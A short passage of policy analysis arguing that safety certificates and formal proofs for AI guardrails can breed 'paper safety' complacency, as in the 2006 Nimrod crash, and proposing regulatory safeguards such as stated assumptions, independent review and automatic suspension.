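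People may treat a certificate as a reason to stop looking for hazards. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before should have identified the hazard. The official inquiry found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues call documents produced this way "paper safety".

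A formal proof could make this worse, because "proved" sounds final and few managers can judge what a specification omits. Automatic checks can also miss omissions, as they missed the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment. Claims of impossibility can mislead officials too. For example, officials might conclude from NIST's summary of Vassilev's theorem that guarantees about guardrails are never worth requesting. The Nimrod's engineers had no formal proof, so the complacency came from how people used the document. Regulators could address that by requiring companies to state the claim and its assumptions wherever they cite the certificate, giving an independent reviewer time to challenge the claim, and suspending the certificate automatically when the system changes.
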